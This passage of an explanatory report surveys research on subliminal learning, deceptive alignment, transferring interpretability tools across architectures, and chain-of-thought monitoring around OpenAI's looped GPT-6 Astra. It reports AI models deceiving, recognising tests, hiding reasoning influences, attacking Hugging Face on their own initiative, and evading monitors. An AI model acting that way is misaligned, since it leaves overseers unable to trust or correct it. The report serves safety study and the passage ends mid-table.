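The good examples also did not need to come early. Tice and colleagues made another model by adding 500 million tokens of the same kind of document in the final 1% of pretraining. After later training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time. The model that had seen such documents throughout pretraining did so 13.2% of the time, after seeing about eleven times as many. This is evidence against a critical period for this kind of behaviour. It also fits poorly with the idea that volume alone decides the outcome, since the late documents made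 up only about 0.1% of the training data.

Adding the documents reduced average scores on ordinary tests by two to four percentage points. Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train, so each recipe was run only once. Choosing between two written options is much easier than acting well in a long task, and the later training was simpler than what leading laboratories do.

### Passing on a trait through unrelated data

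In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a way for one model to pass a trait to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called it subliminal learning. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Give a model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love owls. This is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
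3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In Cloud and colleagues' main example, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, the original model chose the owl about 12% of the time and the student more than 60%. A control student, trained on numbers from a model with no preference for owls, showed no such rise. They also passed on broader misbehaviour from a badly behaved teacher to its student. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different models.

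van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with three open models and added new traits. In Qwen2.5-7B, numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump raised the share of answers naming him from about 0.06% to 78%. Chess moves also carried preferences, though less strongly than numbers. But the method made some animals less popular with the student, and one model, Ministral-8B, hardly changed at all.

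The effect also depends on how the student learns. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it appeared when they trained a small adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It was strongest for medium-sized adapters, and it weakened or disappeared when the student's system prompt (its standing instructions) differed between training and testing. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports no effect in three models when all the weights were trained.

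### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a student that starts from the teacher's original weights can't help moving towards the teacher. Suppose the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount t. For a given input, let J be the table that gives how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jt. To imitate the teacher, the student adjusts its weights to close this gap, and the usual training rule gives the adjustment

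s = ηJᵀJt,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To compare the directions of s and t, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results:

t · s = η‖Jt‖² ≥ 0.

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. Whatever the input, the student never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly in the same direction if the teacher's output on that input has changed. If the teacher's step strengthened a preference for owls, the student's step tends to strengthen it too.

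A made-up model whose output is its first weight plus twice its second shows why the starting point matters. Training changes the teacher's weights by (0.3, 0.1), which raises its output by 0.5. If the student starts with the teacher's original weights and the learning rate η is 0.1, one step of imitation changes its weights by 0.1 × 0.5 × (1, 2) = (0.05, 0.1), so both rise, as the teacher's did. If the student's first weight had started 1 higher, its output would be 0.5 above the trained teacher's, and imitation would lower both weights.

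The proof covers one small training step, but real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training on a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three meaningless spare outputs. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

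At each training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of the student's update with the direction that would improve digit recognition. The two were almost unrelated, but they agreed slightly on 78% of steps, and these small agreements added up to a substantial skill. When the researchers removed the part the two directions shared, the student copied the spare outputs just as well but recognised only 10% of digits.

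The guarantee also weakens when the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that, in small networks, the student learned more as the teacher moved further, but learned less when the teacher had moved very far.

Models inherit the preference along a lineage, which requires both data and a common ancestor. The numbers transmit it mainly to models whose weights respond to them in a similar way, much as early organisms could exchange genes only if their genetic codes were similar.

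### Ten generations

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same original model, trained only on numbers from the generation before. The teacher of the first generation mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The preference was fading, but ten generations were too few to tell whether it would disappear.

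The tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls when the researchers removed the system prompt, but their internal activity still showed a trace of the preference. The researchers took the difference in internal activity between a tenth-generation model and the original model, then added it to the original's activity. The original began to mention owls, even without a system prompt. A test of behaviour alone could therefore miss an inherited trait. The three lineages were not a random sample, because the researchers had chosen two of the first teachers for producing plenty of usable numbers. In another lineage, the teacher mostly answered in words, so few of its answers passed the filter and the trait disappeared.

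*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) warns that a model could pass on a harmful disposition in this way without audits or data filters detecting it. It proposes having the suspect teacher generate several datasets on different tasks, then training a copy of the same base model on each. Each task changes the weights differently, but a hidden trait changes them in nearly the same way every time, so researchers can look for changes common to all the copies.

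### How much the teacher and student have to share

Some accounts treat shared starting weights as essential. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that without them, the student could not trace a pattern in the numbers back to the same preference. The most thorough test so far contradicts this. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared small models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted how often a student's preference for the chosen animal rose above that of every control student:

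| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Typical rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Preferences also passed between models with different architectures, though weakly. Sharing a lineage makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary, at least in these models, most of which had only 160 million weights. Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all of a student's weights, which had not worked in the studies of larger models. But many of their strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that made the students worse at language.

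With other kinds of training data, the transfer of traits depends even less on lineage. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that a trait can pass between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of ordinary questions. Tang and colleagues also tried training the student on its own writing, the general method that Raje and colleagues used to convert transformers into hybrids. Preferences again passed between different models, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. Such a conversion might therefore pass on traits, good or bad, that never appear in the training text.

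### Predicting a model's motives

In the 2022 essay *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger considered how path dependence in training would affect attempts to predict a model's motives. Similar training runs can produce very different models if path dependence is high, depending on what each happens to learn first, but they reach essentially the same solution if it is low.

Hubinger's main concern is a model that behaves well in training only because misbehaving would lead its developers to change it. If training is highly path dependent, this risk depends on the order in which the model learns things. A model that acquires good aims before it understands its own training may keep them, but if it understands its training first, it may begin to behave well for strategic reasons. Training would then do little to correct its aims, because its behavior would already be good. Developers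 would have to study how each run unfolded to predict the model's motives, and a good result might not carry over to the next run. They might also be able to improve the outcome by changing the early stages.

With low path dependence, the order of learning matters little, and the outcome depends mostly on which kind of model the training process favours overall. Hubinger thought this might be the more worrying case. Many different aims would give a model the same strategic reason to behave well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple, so training that favours simple solutions could produce a model with such an aim. A result from one run would be good evidence about similar runs, but changing the early stages of training would do little to avoid a bad result.

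In 2019 Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But on examples such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The standard test would not have revealed that the models had learned different rules.

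By contrast, Chris Mingard and colleagues reported in 2021 that small networks tend to learn the solutions that appear most often when weights are chosen at random from those that fit the data. This suggests that the path of training matters less than how many weight settings produce each solution. Tice and colleagues also cite findings that language-model training is surprisingly stable across different random starts, but none of this work measured a model's motives.

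A new pretraining run starts from new random weights, so nothing stored only in the old weights carries over, even if the run reuses much of the same text. Separately trained models may still come to resemble each other. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared each item's nearest neighbours inside one model with its nearest neighbours inside another, to test whether the models treat the same items as similar. Vision models that did well on a range of tasks resembled each other more than weaker ones did, and better language models matched vision models more closely.

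If this continues, many accidents of early training will matter less, because separate runs will end up with similar internal representations. But the match between language and vision models was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Similar representations would not guarantee similar behaviour either, since two models could represent the doctor and the lawyer the same way and still apply different rules about who visited whom.

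## Whether interpretability and alignment methods carry over to other architectures

If separately trained models learn similar representations, methods for inspecting and controlling one model should work on others too, perhaps even those with a different architecture. How well each method works depends on what it assumes about the model.

### What each method assumes

| Method | How it works | What it needs |
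|---|---|---|
| Output testing | Give the model prompts and examine its answers | Nothing internal |
| Preference training | Score the model's answers and make the better ones more likely | Outputs that a person or program can score |
| Probe | Train a small classifier to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's internal state | A readable state that holds the information in a simple form |
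| Steering vector | Add a chosen direction to the internal state | Behaviour that depends on such a direction |
| Sparse autoencoder | Train a second network to rewrite each state as a sum of a few features | Features that are sparse and roughly linear |
| Logit lens | Convert an intermediate state directly into words | Intermediate states in the same format as the final one |

The internal state is usually the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token. Each layer takes the list as input and adds its output to the list's values. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for each possible next token.

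The logit lens applies that table early, to the state h after some layer. If the later layers add u, the final state is h + u. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) explains that the lens in effect assumes u is zero. Suppose the first number in the list is the score for "Paris" and the second is the score for "Rome". If h is (2, 1), the lens returns "Paris". But if the later layers add (0, 3), the final state is (2, 4) and the model writes "Rome". *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tuned lens, which reduces this problem by training a small correction for each layer.

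A sparse autoencoder approximates a state x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a direction and only a few of the thousands of f values are above zero at any one time. A feature might be active only on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, for example.

None of these methods requires attention, but many versions of preference training also need the probability that the model assigns to a whole answer. For a left-to-right model, this is the product of its token probabilities, but for a text-diffusion model developers have to estimate it.

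### Tests on recurrent models

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three of these methods on the recurrent architectures Mamba and RWKV. They compared the results with those from transformers of similar size, including BTLM-3B, which had the same pretraining data as their main Mamba model.

The researchers tested steering with multiple-choice questions about seven kinds of behaviour, such as refusing requests, flattering the user and trying to avoid being shut down. They averaged the model's states for answers that showed the behaviour, subtracted the average for answers that did not, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's states while it answered. In models with about 3 billion weights, the largest change in the probability of any behaviour was 0.15 for Mamba and 0.20 for the transformer. Steering hardly affected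 refusal or flattery. In larger models, it had smaller but steadier effects on RWKV than on Llama 2.

Paulo and colleagues could also steer the recurrent models through their memory, which ordinary transformers do not have. When they added a direction for French to RWKV's memory just before it answered an English request, it responded in French with a story about a dog.

The tuned lens also worked on Mamba, and its predictions improved steadily from layer to layer, as they do in transformers. The plain logit lens did badly in the early layers. Mamba uses the same embedding matrix for input and output, so the lens tended to return the current input token.

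The test of probes came closest to a real safety problem. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly when it contained Bob. Probes trained only on Alice prompts could still recover the correct answer from Mamba's internal state when Mamba gave the wrong one. Most scored above 70% (guessing scores 50%), even on harder questions than those they were trained on. But the researchers had trained the models to give false answers, and a model that learned to deceive by itself might not store the truth where probes can recover it as easily.

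These results probably depend a lot on what the designs have in common. Mamba and RWKV have no attention, but their layers still add to a residual stream. Paulo and colleagues point out that the tuned lens depends only on that structure.

### Comparing features across architectures

A probe can succeed on two models that represent most things differently. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared representations directly. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of two small models, the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which share a tokenizer and pretraining dataset. For each Pythia feature, they then found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it over a million tokens.

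| Comparison | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Two Pythia models with different random starts | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the mismatch between Pythia and Mamba appears even when the architecture stays the same. Much of it comes from the autoencoders, because training them twice on the same model produces slightly different features.

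The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those that activate on a single word. More abstract features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The features that matter most for safety, such as any that represent deception, are probably among the more abstract ones.

Individual neurons hardly matched, and Mamba has no close counterpart to the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward network. Wang, Ge and colleagues also found that the two models continue repeated sequences in similar ways, but that Mamba often stores information about a token one position late. A tool that checked only the token's own position would miss that information.

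*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) adds little to the earlier evidence, despite a more striking result. It reports that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a feature in a smaller Pythia model, but it counts two features as aligned if more than 35% of the tokens that activate either one activate both. No pair's overlap exceeded 41%, and the study did not measure how much overlap unrelated features would have.

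Even a small change within the transformer may affect what interpretability researchers find. Some developers have attention heads share keys and values to save memory, and this may also make models easier to inspect. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) looked for circuits, the groups of components that together produce a behaviour. In models with this sharing, the circuits for recalling facts involved fewer components and changed less between easy and hard facts. The models also differed in their training, so sharing may not be the cause.

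### Mixtures of experts and diffusion models

Mixture-of-experts models may be easier to inspect as well. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) finds that they have fewer features sharing the same neurons than ordinary models of equal size. Individual experts also offer a new way to steer a model, which *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) demonstrates in models where each expert adds a single direction to the residual stream. Most large models have much more complicated experts, so the method may not work as well on them.

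Text diffusion models required more changes. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two of them, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and described the transfer as "not plug-and-play". They had to decide whether to collect training data from the blank positions in a passage or the filled ones. To steer the models, they had to reapply the chosen direction in every round of revision and decide whether to apply it at every position or only at the remaining blanks.

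With these changes, the autoencoders found features that another language model could describe and recognise. Steering often worked better than in ordinary models. In the deepest layer tested, Dream's best result was 0.38 on a score that combines how well steering produced the intended change with how fluent the text was, compared with −0.02 for the transformer Qwen2.5-7B. In one middle layer, Qwen did slightly better, with 0.14 to Dream's 0.11.

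### Reading the states of looped models

Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion weights, is easier to inspect than one might expect, given that looping lets a model do more work before it writes anything. Its developers varied the number of loops at random during training, so its closing layers learned to turn the state after any loop into a prediction. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) used those layers to find the answer Huginn would have given if it had stopped after each of 30 loops.

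In a test of 260 multiple-choice questions, Huginn switched answers in 32% of cases. When asked how starfish are classified, for example, it first ranked "fish" highest and then "echinoderm". In 72% of the switches, the earlier answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, but only 52% ended on the correct answer.

Each of these readings gives exactly the answer the model would have written at that point, but not the reasoning behind it. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for that reasoning in sums such as 2 × 3 + 1, where a model working step by step should reach 6 before 7. They found no sign of this order in 67 sums that Huginn got right. This may partly be because Huginn is a weak model. Without written reasoning, it solved fewer than 5% of a set of school mathematics problems, even with 256 loops.

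The decoding method also made a large difference. After the last of the repeated layers, the logit lens returned unrelated words such as "unity" and "friendships", while Huginn's own closing layers decoded the same state into digits. This fits Cui and Ye's results, because they read the state with the closing layers, and only at the end of a loop.

Another kind of model reasons by feeding its final internal state back in as the next input, in place of a word. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) examined two such methods, Coconut and CODI, in models with up to about a billion weights. For each hidden step, they listed the ten tokens closest to the model's state and searched them for the expected calculation. They found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of the arithmetic problems the models answered correctly, and found one less often when the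 answer was wrong. But the models had learned from written solutions, which makes readable steps more likely. A model that learned without such examples might use steps that don't correspond to words.

### Anthropic's newer tools

In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the state there would affect the final state at the same token and later ones, and average the results over 1,000 prompts. This gives a table J. They then read a state h by computing

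softmax(W norm(Jh)),

where W is the unembedding matrix and norm rescales the numbers. If J left h unchanged, this would be the logit lens. J corrects for the fact that a middle layer may store "Italy" in a form that the final table would read as something else.

The lens returns words the model is in a position to say, including ones it never writes. During some safety tests, these included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests the model had recognised that it was being tested. Gurnee and colleagues compare the representations behind these words to a workspace, because many parts of the model can use them.

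The lens relies on a residual stream and a fixed output table, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. A model converted from tokens to bytes would keep the residual stream, but the lens would return bytes instead of words.

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) tested whether the lens works on looped models. They used Huginn, run with 16 loops, and Ouro-2.6B, which runs through its 48 layers four times. Ordinary recording software kept only the state from the last pass and gave no error, so they wrote an adapter that treats each pass as a separate set of layers.

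A single lens still failed on Ouro, returning mostly punctuation for the first three passes. Wang and Reid solved this by fitting a separate lens for the end of each pass. For the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the lenses returned words about footwear in the first pass and "Italy" in the second.

Wang and Reid found Ouro's reasoning harder to change than to read. When they replaced one concept with another in Qwen3.6-27B, the standard model they used for comparison, the answer changed as intended in 42% of trials. In Ouro, it did so in 21% of trials when they made the replacement only in the second pass, because later passes often restored the original answer, and in 38% when they repeated it in every remaining pass. Removing a single concept in the second pass changed none of the 42 answers they tested. A safety control that acts on only one pass could therefore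 seem to work without affecting what the model does.

Wang and Reid used one model of each kind, so they could not separate the effects of looping from those of size and training. They also warn that their lens can't detect information that isn't affecting the next token. That limit applied to all three models, and it means the lens could miss a plan that a model was not yet acting on.

Anthropic's other new tool describes a language model's internal states in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. One writes a description of a state, and the other tries to reconstruct the state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. After training, the pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the states.

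The descriptions can contain false details, so researchers have to check them by other means. Even so, they helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

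Both models in the pair start as copies of the model under study, so the tool is tied more to one set of weights than to an architecture. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a related tool, the Activation Oracle, is also a fine-tuned version of the model it describes. A new model therefore needs a new tool, even if its architecture is the same. However, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a pair trained for one model worked almost as well on lightly fine-tuned descendants of that model.

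### What a change of architecture would cost

The table ranks the methods roughly from least to most affected. The entries for natural language autoencoders and preference training are inferences from how those two methods work, while most of the others follow from the experiments above.

| Method | Recurrent model with a residual stream | Looped or diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Output testing | Reuse | Reuse |
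| Preference training | Repeat | Repeat; redesign for diffusion if it needs answer probabilities |
| Probes | Retrain | Retrain, after choosing which pass or round to read |
| Natural language autoencoders | Retrain | Retrain, after choosing which pass or round to describe |
| Sparse autoencoders | Retrain | Retrain for loops; redesign data collection for diffusion |
| Steering vectors | Recompute | Redesign when and where to apply them |
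| Logit and Jacobian lenses | Refit or adjust | Redesign |
| Study of particular attention heads | No longer possible if the model has no attention | Still possible if the model keeps attention |

Changing architecture adds little retraining, because researchers have to retrain most of these tools for each new transformer anyway. The extra work is in redesigning the tools, and so far that has been modest. Two researchers adapted the Jacobian lens to looped models within about two months of its publication, and fitting the lenses for Ouro took a few hours. Larger models would take more computing, but the greater difficulty may be noticing that a tool needs redesigning. The recording software that lost three of Ouro's four passes gave no warning, and an auditor might have taken its output for a full record.

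A method becomes impossible to use only when a model lacks what the method examines. Researchers can't study attention heads in a model without attention, or read the chain of thought of a model that doesn't write one. If attention is missing, they can look for another part that does the same job. A missing chain of thought is more serious, because methods for reading internal states have so far recovered mostly single words or short, unreliable descriptions.

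### Safety tools as a reason to keep the transformer

Safety researchers already have tools for studying transformers, which gives them a reason to want developers to keep using that architecture. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods for safety, concentrates on transformers that generate text from left to right because they are among the most widely used and studied models. It warns that the methods it covers may not work on other architectures. *nnterp* (2025) describes several software libraries for studying transformers and says that differences in naming and structure make it hard to use one tool across many models.

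A researcher who chooses another architecture may have to build tools that already exist for transformers. Nagaraj and colleagues could download an autoencoder for Pythia but had to train their own for Mamba, because they found no good public one for the layers they needed. Each new tool for transformers makes them more attractive to study, which is Arthur's mechanism on a small scale.

The availability of safety tools probably has little effect on which architecture developers choose, since safety researchers seldom choose the architecture of a commercial model. The effect would be stronger if companies had to inspect a model's internal states before releasing it. A new architecture without working inspection tools would then take longer to release, so the company would bear some of the burden that changing architectures places on safety researchers.

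Such pressure might not make models safer. Mixture-of-experts models may have cleaner features than ordinary transformers, and training with a variable number of loops made Huginn's states easier to decode. If researchers defended the standard transformer mainly because they had already built tools for it, they could discourage a design that was easier to inspect.

Developers could reduce the problem by releasing interpretability tools along with new models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their training code and finished autoencoders for several open models, so other researchers don't need to train their own.

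## Readable reasoning and the looped design of GPT-6 Astra

No tool for inspecting a model's internal states can yet replace a readable chain of thought. Language models write one largely because of a limit in the transformer's design that developers can loosen. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly does more of its reasoning internally, and safety researchers argued over whether the company had put an important safety method at risk.

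### Why a transformer has to write

A model's serial depth is the number of computing steps it can take one after another without writing anything readable. In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers fixes this depth. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text the model writes.

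In a hypothetical transformer with 100 layers, layer 60 can use layer 59's output for the current token and, through attention, for earlier tokens. It can't use layer 80's output, even for the first word of the prompt. So no chain of dependent steps can run through more than 100 layers before the model writes a token, however long the prompt is. The new token then enters at the first layer, which makes another 100 layers available. Over a 1,000-token chain of thought, a calculation could run through about 100,000 layers in sequence, but it would have to pass through the text about 1,000 times.

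The text can also carry little information compared with the model's internal state. Each token Qwen3.8-27B generates comes from a table of 248,320, so it carries at most log₂(248,320) ≈ 18 bits. The internal state used to select that token is a list of 5,120 numbers.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring might work. A model has to write out some of its working when a task needs more serial steps than its layers allow. On easier tasks, it may still tend to write out its reasoning. They consider the second reason less robust, since further training could weaken this tendency.

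Even on hard tasks, people may not understand the reasoning a model writes out. The model could in principle give words its own meanings, although pretraining on human writing gives it a strong tendency to use them as people do. The text may also omit the reasoning a monitor most needs. Some harmful actions may take little reasoning, particularly as companies give models more high-stakes work.

The transformer's fixed depth and parallel training suited the available chips, and its training data happened to be human language. Nobody designed it to make its reasoning readable, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) attributes that readability to luck.

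Since then, some developers have tried to protect readable reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to train the reasoning to look good. OpenAI has tried to reward only the results of the reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to disguise the reasoning itself.

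Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity "fragile". More reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, could make the text drift away from ordinary English. Training that acts on the chain of thought, directly or by accident, could teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable. A new architecture could also let models reason at length without writing. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and explain their decision if they deployed a model whose architecture made its reasoning unreadable.

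### How a looped transformer works

One of the architectures that Korbak and colleagues cited was Huginn, the looped model whose intermediate answers researchers later decoded. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe how it produces a token:

1. Two opening layers turn the text so far, x, into a set of internal states, e.
2. The model fills a second set of states, s₀, with random numbers.
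3. Four middle layers combine e with s₀ to produce s₁, then combine e with s₁ to produce s₂, and so on for r loops.
4. Two closing layers turn the last result into a probability for each possible next token.

If P, R and C stand for the opening, middle and closing layers, the calculation is

e = P(x), sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1 to r, and p = C(sᵣ).

The middle layers need e in every loop because it describes the problem. Without it, they would have only their previous result to work from. The random start encourages the loop to reach the same answer wherever it begins.

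Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, with an average of 32. Most values were below the average, but a few were much higher. To save memory, they traced errors back through only the last eight loops when adjusting the weights.

Huginn has only eight layers of weights, but with 32 loops its serial depth, counted in layers, is

2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132.

The model is 260 layers deep at 64 loops, the most that researchers have used effectively with it. More loops improved its scores on reasoning tests, and at the high end it used as much computation as a model with about 50 billion weights. Its scores on school mathematics kept improving up to a higher number of loops than its scores on easier science questions did.

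A looped model can still write a chain of thought. Looping adds computation before each token, as adding more ordinary layers would, so the model may need to write fewer tokens. Geiping and colleagues see this as an advantage because they consider it wasteful to force compute-intensive internal reasoning through a single word at a time, but that restriction is what makes monitoring possible. They also point out that a looped model needs less memory than one that writes long chains of thought and can learn without specially written examples of reasoning.

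The number of loops alone is a poor measure of depth. Ouro-2.6B runs through its 48 layers four times, which gives it a depth of 192, greater than Huginn's depth at 32 loops. Loopie, a mixture-of-experts model from July 2026 with 20 billion weights, loops twice. A 32-layer model that loops twice is as deep as an ordinary 64-layer model, and there is no obvious reason its chain of thought should be harder to monitor.

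### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind the model's better performance would also make less of its thinking visible. The technique was recurrent depth, or looping.

The first reactions were strongly critical. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). "Neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning that a model does in its internal states instead of in words. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the AI industry's few red lines.

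Kahn (2026) explains part of the alarm in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*. In July, several OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. OpenAI had said it would invest heavily in monitoring chains of thought to prevent similar incidents.

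Pachocki replied within hours that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring and that Astra's serial depth was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He promised more detail about the design later.

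This answered the most alarming version of the story, in which Astra would do nearly all its reasoning out of sight. It did little to address the concern that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, which Kahn reports worried several experts more than Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

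The two sides started from much the same view of the risk. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides had co-written the 2025 warning. Its authors include Pachocki, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo.

### What the system card measured

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a report on its safety testing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

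In the main tests, Astra did a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, researchers gave Astra a hint and asked the monitor whether the hint had affected Astra's answer. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything.

The score is the share of real cases that the monitor detects multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80% of real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing.

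When the monitor was given only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. It also did worse on Astra when it was given everything. It did better on Astra when it was given only the actions, though OpenAI attributes part of that improvement to faults in the tests.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, left out evidence more often, and were sometimes empty. When the two models' chains of thought were equally long, much of the gap closed in several tests, but the gap remained in others. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion affected Astra's answers, but its chain of thought contained what looked like an independent reason for them.

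The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measured how well Astra could solve competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. It estimated that Astra solves half of the problems that take people 30.9 minutes, while Sol solves half of those that take people 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

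Astra also had much more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as using only lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. The more a model can shape its reasoning text at will, the less reliable that text is as evidence for a monitor. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

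The institute measured Astra's abilities. It did not test how often monitors fail to catch Astra in practice, and it makes no claim about the model's overall monitorability. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text. When a task was hard enough to require a chain of thought, the evidence still appeared there.

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra was that it behaves better than Sol. In one comparison, both models continued 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's coding work, and a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's as seriously misaligned. The monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, so Astra might have received fewer flags partly because it wrote less. Astra also did better in tests that measured outcomes, which do not have this weakness. In simulated office work without special instructions about asking for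 approval, Astra caused an unwanted outcome 3.4% of the time and Sol 18.8%. But OpenAI found that Astra was more likely than Sol to mention in its reasoning that it might be in a test, which makes good behaviour in any test less reassuring.

### A small step or a precedent

How serious the looping is depends largely on how many loops later models use. Suppose GPT-4 had 100 layers (an invented figure) and a newer model has 20 opening layers, 40 middle layers that repeat, and 20 closing layers. With r loops, its depth is 40 + 40r. Suppose also that some plan takes 10,000 steps, each of which depends on the one before and occupies one layer. The table gives the fewest tokens the model would have to write on the way:

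| Design | Layers before each token | Fewest tokens written along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 100 | 99 |
| 4 loops | 200 | 49 |
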